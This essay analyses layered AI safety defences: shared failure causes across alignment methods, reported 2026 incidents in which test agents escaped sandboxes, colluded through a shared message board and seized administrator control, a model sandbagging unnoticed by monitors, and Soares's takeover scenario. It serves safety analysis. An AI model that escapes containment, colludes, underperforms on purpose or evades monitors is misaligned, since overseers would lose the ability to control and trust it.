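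Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model how layers affect each other, but they do discuss "risk factors" that weaken several layers without being a direct threat. For example, a regional war could damage the international cooperation on which many defences depend. They also cite the deadliest accident in aviation, a runway collision between two planes with a cause that the airport's safety planners would not have considered. A terrorist attack at another airport had sent extra planes to this one, and the congestion made it impossible to keep taxiing planes off the runway used for take-off.

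Their paper also treats deliberate actors, including AI systems, as a special danger, because they can anticipate people's plans for survival and respond to them. A second shelter gives people another chance to survive an asteroid, but an opponent that knows about both shelters can plan for both.

### Whether alignment methods share weaknesses

A company might hope to make a model safe by combining several alignment methods. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether such methods would fail independently. With ten methods that each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the methods always fail together.

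Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that might make a method fail. The conditions include very rapid jumps in capability, collusion between AI systems, and models that pretend to be aligned from early in training. Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models:

- learning from people's ratings of the model's answers
- learning from another AI system's ratings
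- having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model

By their assessment, all three are vulnerable to the same five of the seven conditions, and the second and third are also vulnerable to collusion. A company that used all three would therefore have protection closer to one layer than to three.

Other methods share fewer weaknesses. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, which could expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. It might miss deception in a model that learned to deceive early, but it is less vulnerable than debate to collusion and works better on tasks that people find hard to judge. Dung and Mai think the two methods could complement each other well if researchers can make them work together. Both are still vulnerable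 to models that behave well in training and then apply what they learned in dangerous ways elsewhere, a problem that affects six of the seven methods.

The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals. It would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so a company in a race has good reason not to use it. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to try it. Whether a company has independent layers therefore depends partly on how much capability its leaders are willing to give up.

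Dung and Mai also argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method if it fails in different cases. Suppose a company's existing method fails 10% of the time. It could add one that fails 5% of the time overall, but 40% of the time when the first has failed, so both would fail together 4% of the time. Or it could add one that fails 30% of the time whether or not the first has failed, so both would fail together 3% of the time.

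This analysis is weaker evidence than a test would be. Dung and Mai call it exploratory, and it rests on their judgement of each method. It also isn't always consistent. Their table marks one method, iterated amplification, as safe from deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. Two methods can also share a weakness without failing on the same model. The paper covers only methods that make the model itself safer, leaving out monitoring and pre-release testing, which Dung and Mai consider promising because they work differently. A sandbox, for example, doesn't depend on whether the model's training succeeded.

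### Missing layers in 2026

In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, there were hardly any layers whose protection could multiply. The company acknowledged in August that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. When somebody left the internet connection open, few other safeguards were in place.

The company has since added several layers, including written limits, trial escapes and a filter that blocks escape attempts. It also wants testers to watch the model as it works, using a monitor that is given the limits and can end the exercise. Ideally, they would also put a second sandbox around the first during trial escapes.

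These layers aren't fully independent. The prompt and the monitor both depend on a correct description of what the model may attack. In one of the July incidents, a fictional target had the same name as a real company. If testers repeated that mistake and gave the name to both the model and the monitor, the monitor might approve an attack on the real company. The second sandbox and the closed internet connection would still help, because neither depends on the description.

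One layer can also damage another. When Anthropic built a version of its escape filter for training, it had to modify the filter so that the model wouldn't have an incentive to evade it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that a monitor becomes less reliable if developers train a model using the monitor's scores.

OpenAI had more layers than Anthropic, but a single software service weakened several of them. Agents used the service as both a way out and a message board, and many research tasks shared the same login for it. The agents needed no security flaw to build the first message board, because the login already let them all read and write files there. In June, they also used it as the starting point for taking administrator control. OpenAI concluded that companies need "multiple, overlapping, and independent" controls for preventing, detecting and limiting attacks.

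OpenAI's ordinary safeguards would probably have made a large difference. The set of customer instructions and software cut attacks more than a hundredfold in OpenAI's preliminary tests. Its auto-review system uses a second model to check risky actions before they run, and either blocks them or asks the user. This system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record that OpenAI tested.

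If the two safeguards were independent and the reviewer stopped 80% of the remaining attacks, together they would cut attacks by a factor of 500. The true figure could be much closer to 100, because an agent that attacks despite clear instructions may have found a convincing reason to, and the reviewer might find the same reason convincing. Still, a hundredfold (99%) reduction from one layer is much better than the 90% in the five-layer example.

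These safeguards didn't help in July because OpenAI had left them out of the tests. As the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, nothing then prevented the models from trying to break out. If testers switch off two of five independent layers, the chance of a failure per run rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

Anthropic notes that hacking tests favour models that are persistent and creative at getting round obstacles, and that testers run these tests many thousands of times. If testers also remove the filters to measure a model's full ability, the agent faces the fewest layers when it is searching hardest and has the most chances to get past them. Those testers need to add other layers to compensate.

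### When the lapse matters most and when the decision does

The two views of AI risk imply different beliefs about whether layers of defence multiply their protection. Suppose a model would cause a catastrophe if it got past all five layers once, and there is a 10% chance that a lapse has disabled two of them.

| | Independent layers | A tenth of failures have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with all five layers working | 0.001% | 1.00% |
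| Risk with only three working | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| Overall risk | 0.011% | 1.01% |
| Reduction from preventing the lapse | 91% | Less than 1% |

If the layers are independent, careful staff can bring the risk down to 1 in 100,000. Leaders might reasonably accept that for a very useful model, and lapses would then be the main concern. This is the strongest argument for bold scaling with good engineering. If the layers share a cause of failure, the risk stays at about 1 in 100 even if the staff do everything right. Deciding not to build the model would remove all the risk in either case, but in the second case almost nothing else would help.

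However, a shared cause of failure can be an operational problem. If one login opens every system, staff can replace it, as OpenAI did for new research tasks within about a day of finding the damage. But if the layers could all fail because the model can outthink everyone who designed them, better staff work won't remove that cause.

Capability is a common cause of this second kind, because a stronger model can make every layer less reliable at the same time. If each of five independent layers missed 30% of failures instead of 10%, about 1 in 410 would get through, 243 times as many. If better safeguards cut each layer's miss rate to 5%, only about 1 in 3.2 million would. Scaling is therefore tolerable only if the safeguards improve about as fast as the models.

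In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra called it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, because agents would be much more capable in six months. If they still had the same motives as the agents in the Hugging Face attack, they would try their hardest to find the holes. She wants researchers to develop ways to stop models from being motivated to cheat, and she wants enforceable rules for every company. Changing the motives would make all the other layers more reliable, because the failures they had to stop would be much closer to random faults than to deliberate attacks.

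### Holding long enough to stop

Nate Soares's objection to the Pacing the Frontier letter implies that no number of layers would be enough against AI that improves itself. In comments quoted by Mowshowitz, he imagines AI systems that hide their tracks, copy themselves, raise their own intelligence and develop their own technology, until they run automated factories that no longer need people. He thinks society should not build such systems. In beta-factor terms, Soares expects every layer to fail for the same reason, which is that people designed it and the AI is far more intelligent than people.

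Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but replied that security measures and oversight help "on the margin". He read the letter as claiming only that they were necessary, not that they would be sufficient.

Another reply is that the layers don't have to hold forever. They only have to hold until somebody notices the trouble and stops the model. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give similar advice about disasters that spread: detect the damage early, and keep plans ready so that little time passes before the response. If a model would take an average of T days to break out and staff would take an average of D days to detect and stop it, a simple model puts the chance that it breaks out first at

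D ÷ (T + D).

With T = 100 and D = 5, the chance is about 5%. If a more capable model needed only 10 days to break out, the chance would rise to 33%. If it could also hide its attempts so that detection took 50 days, the chance would be 83%.

The reply is therefore convincing for models whose misbehaviour staff can still recognise, including those in the 2026 incidents. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents left extensive records, and AISI's staff ended every run within an hour of an alert. The reply doesn't answer Soares, who is talking about systems that would be better than people at both breaking out and hiding. A company relying on it would have to stop scaling before its models reached that point, and it may not know where that point is, since Astra could already underperform on purpose without OpenAI's monitors noticing.

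Detection also achieves nothing unless people act on it, as OpenAI's response to the alert of 27 June showed.
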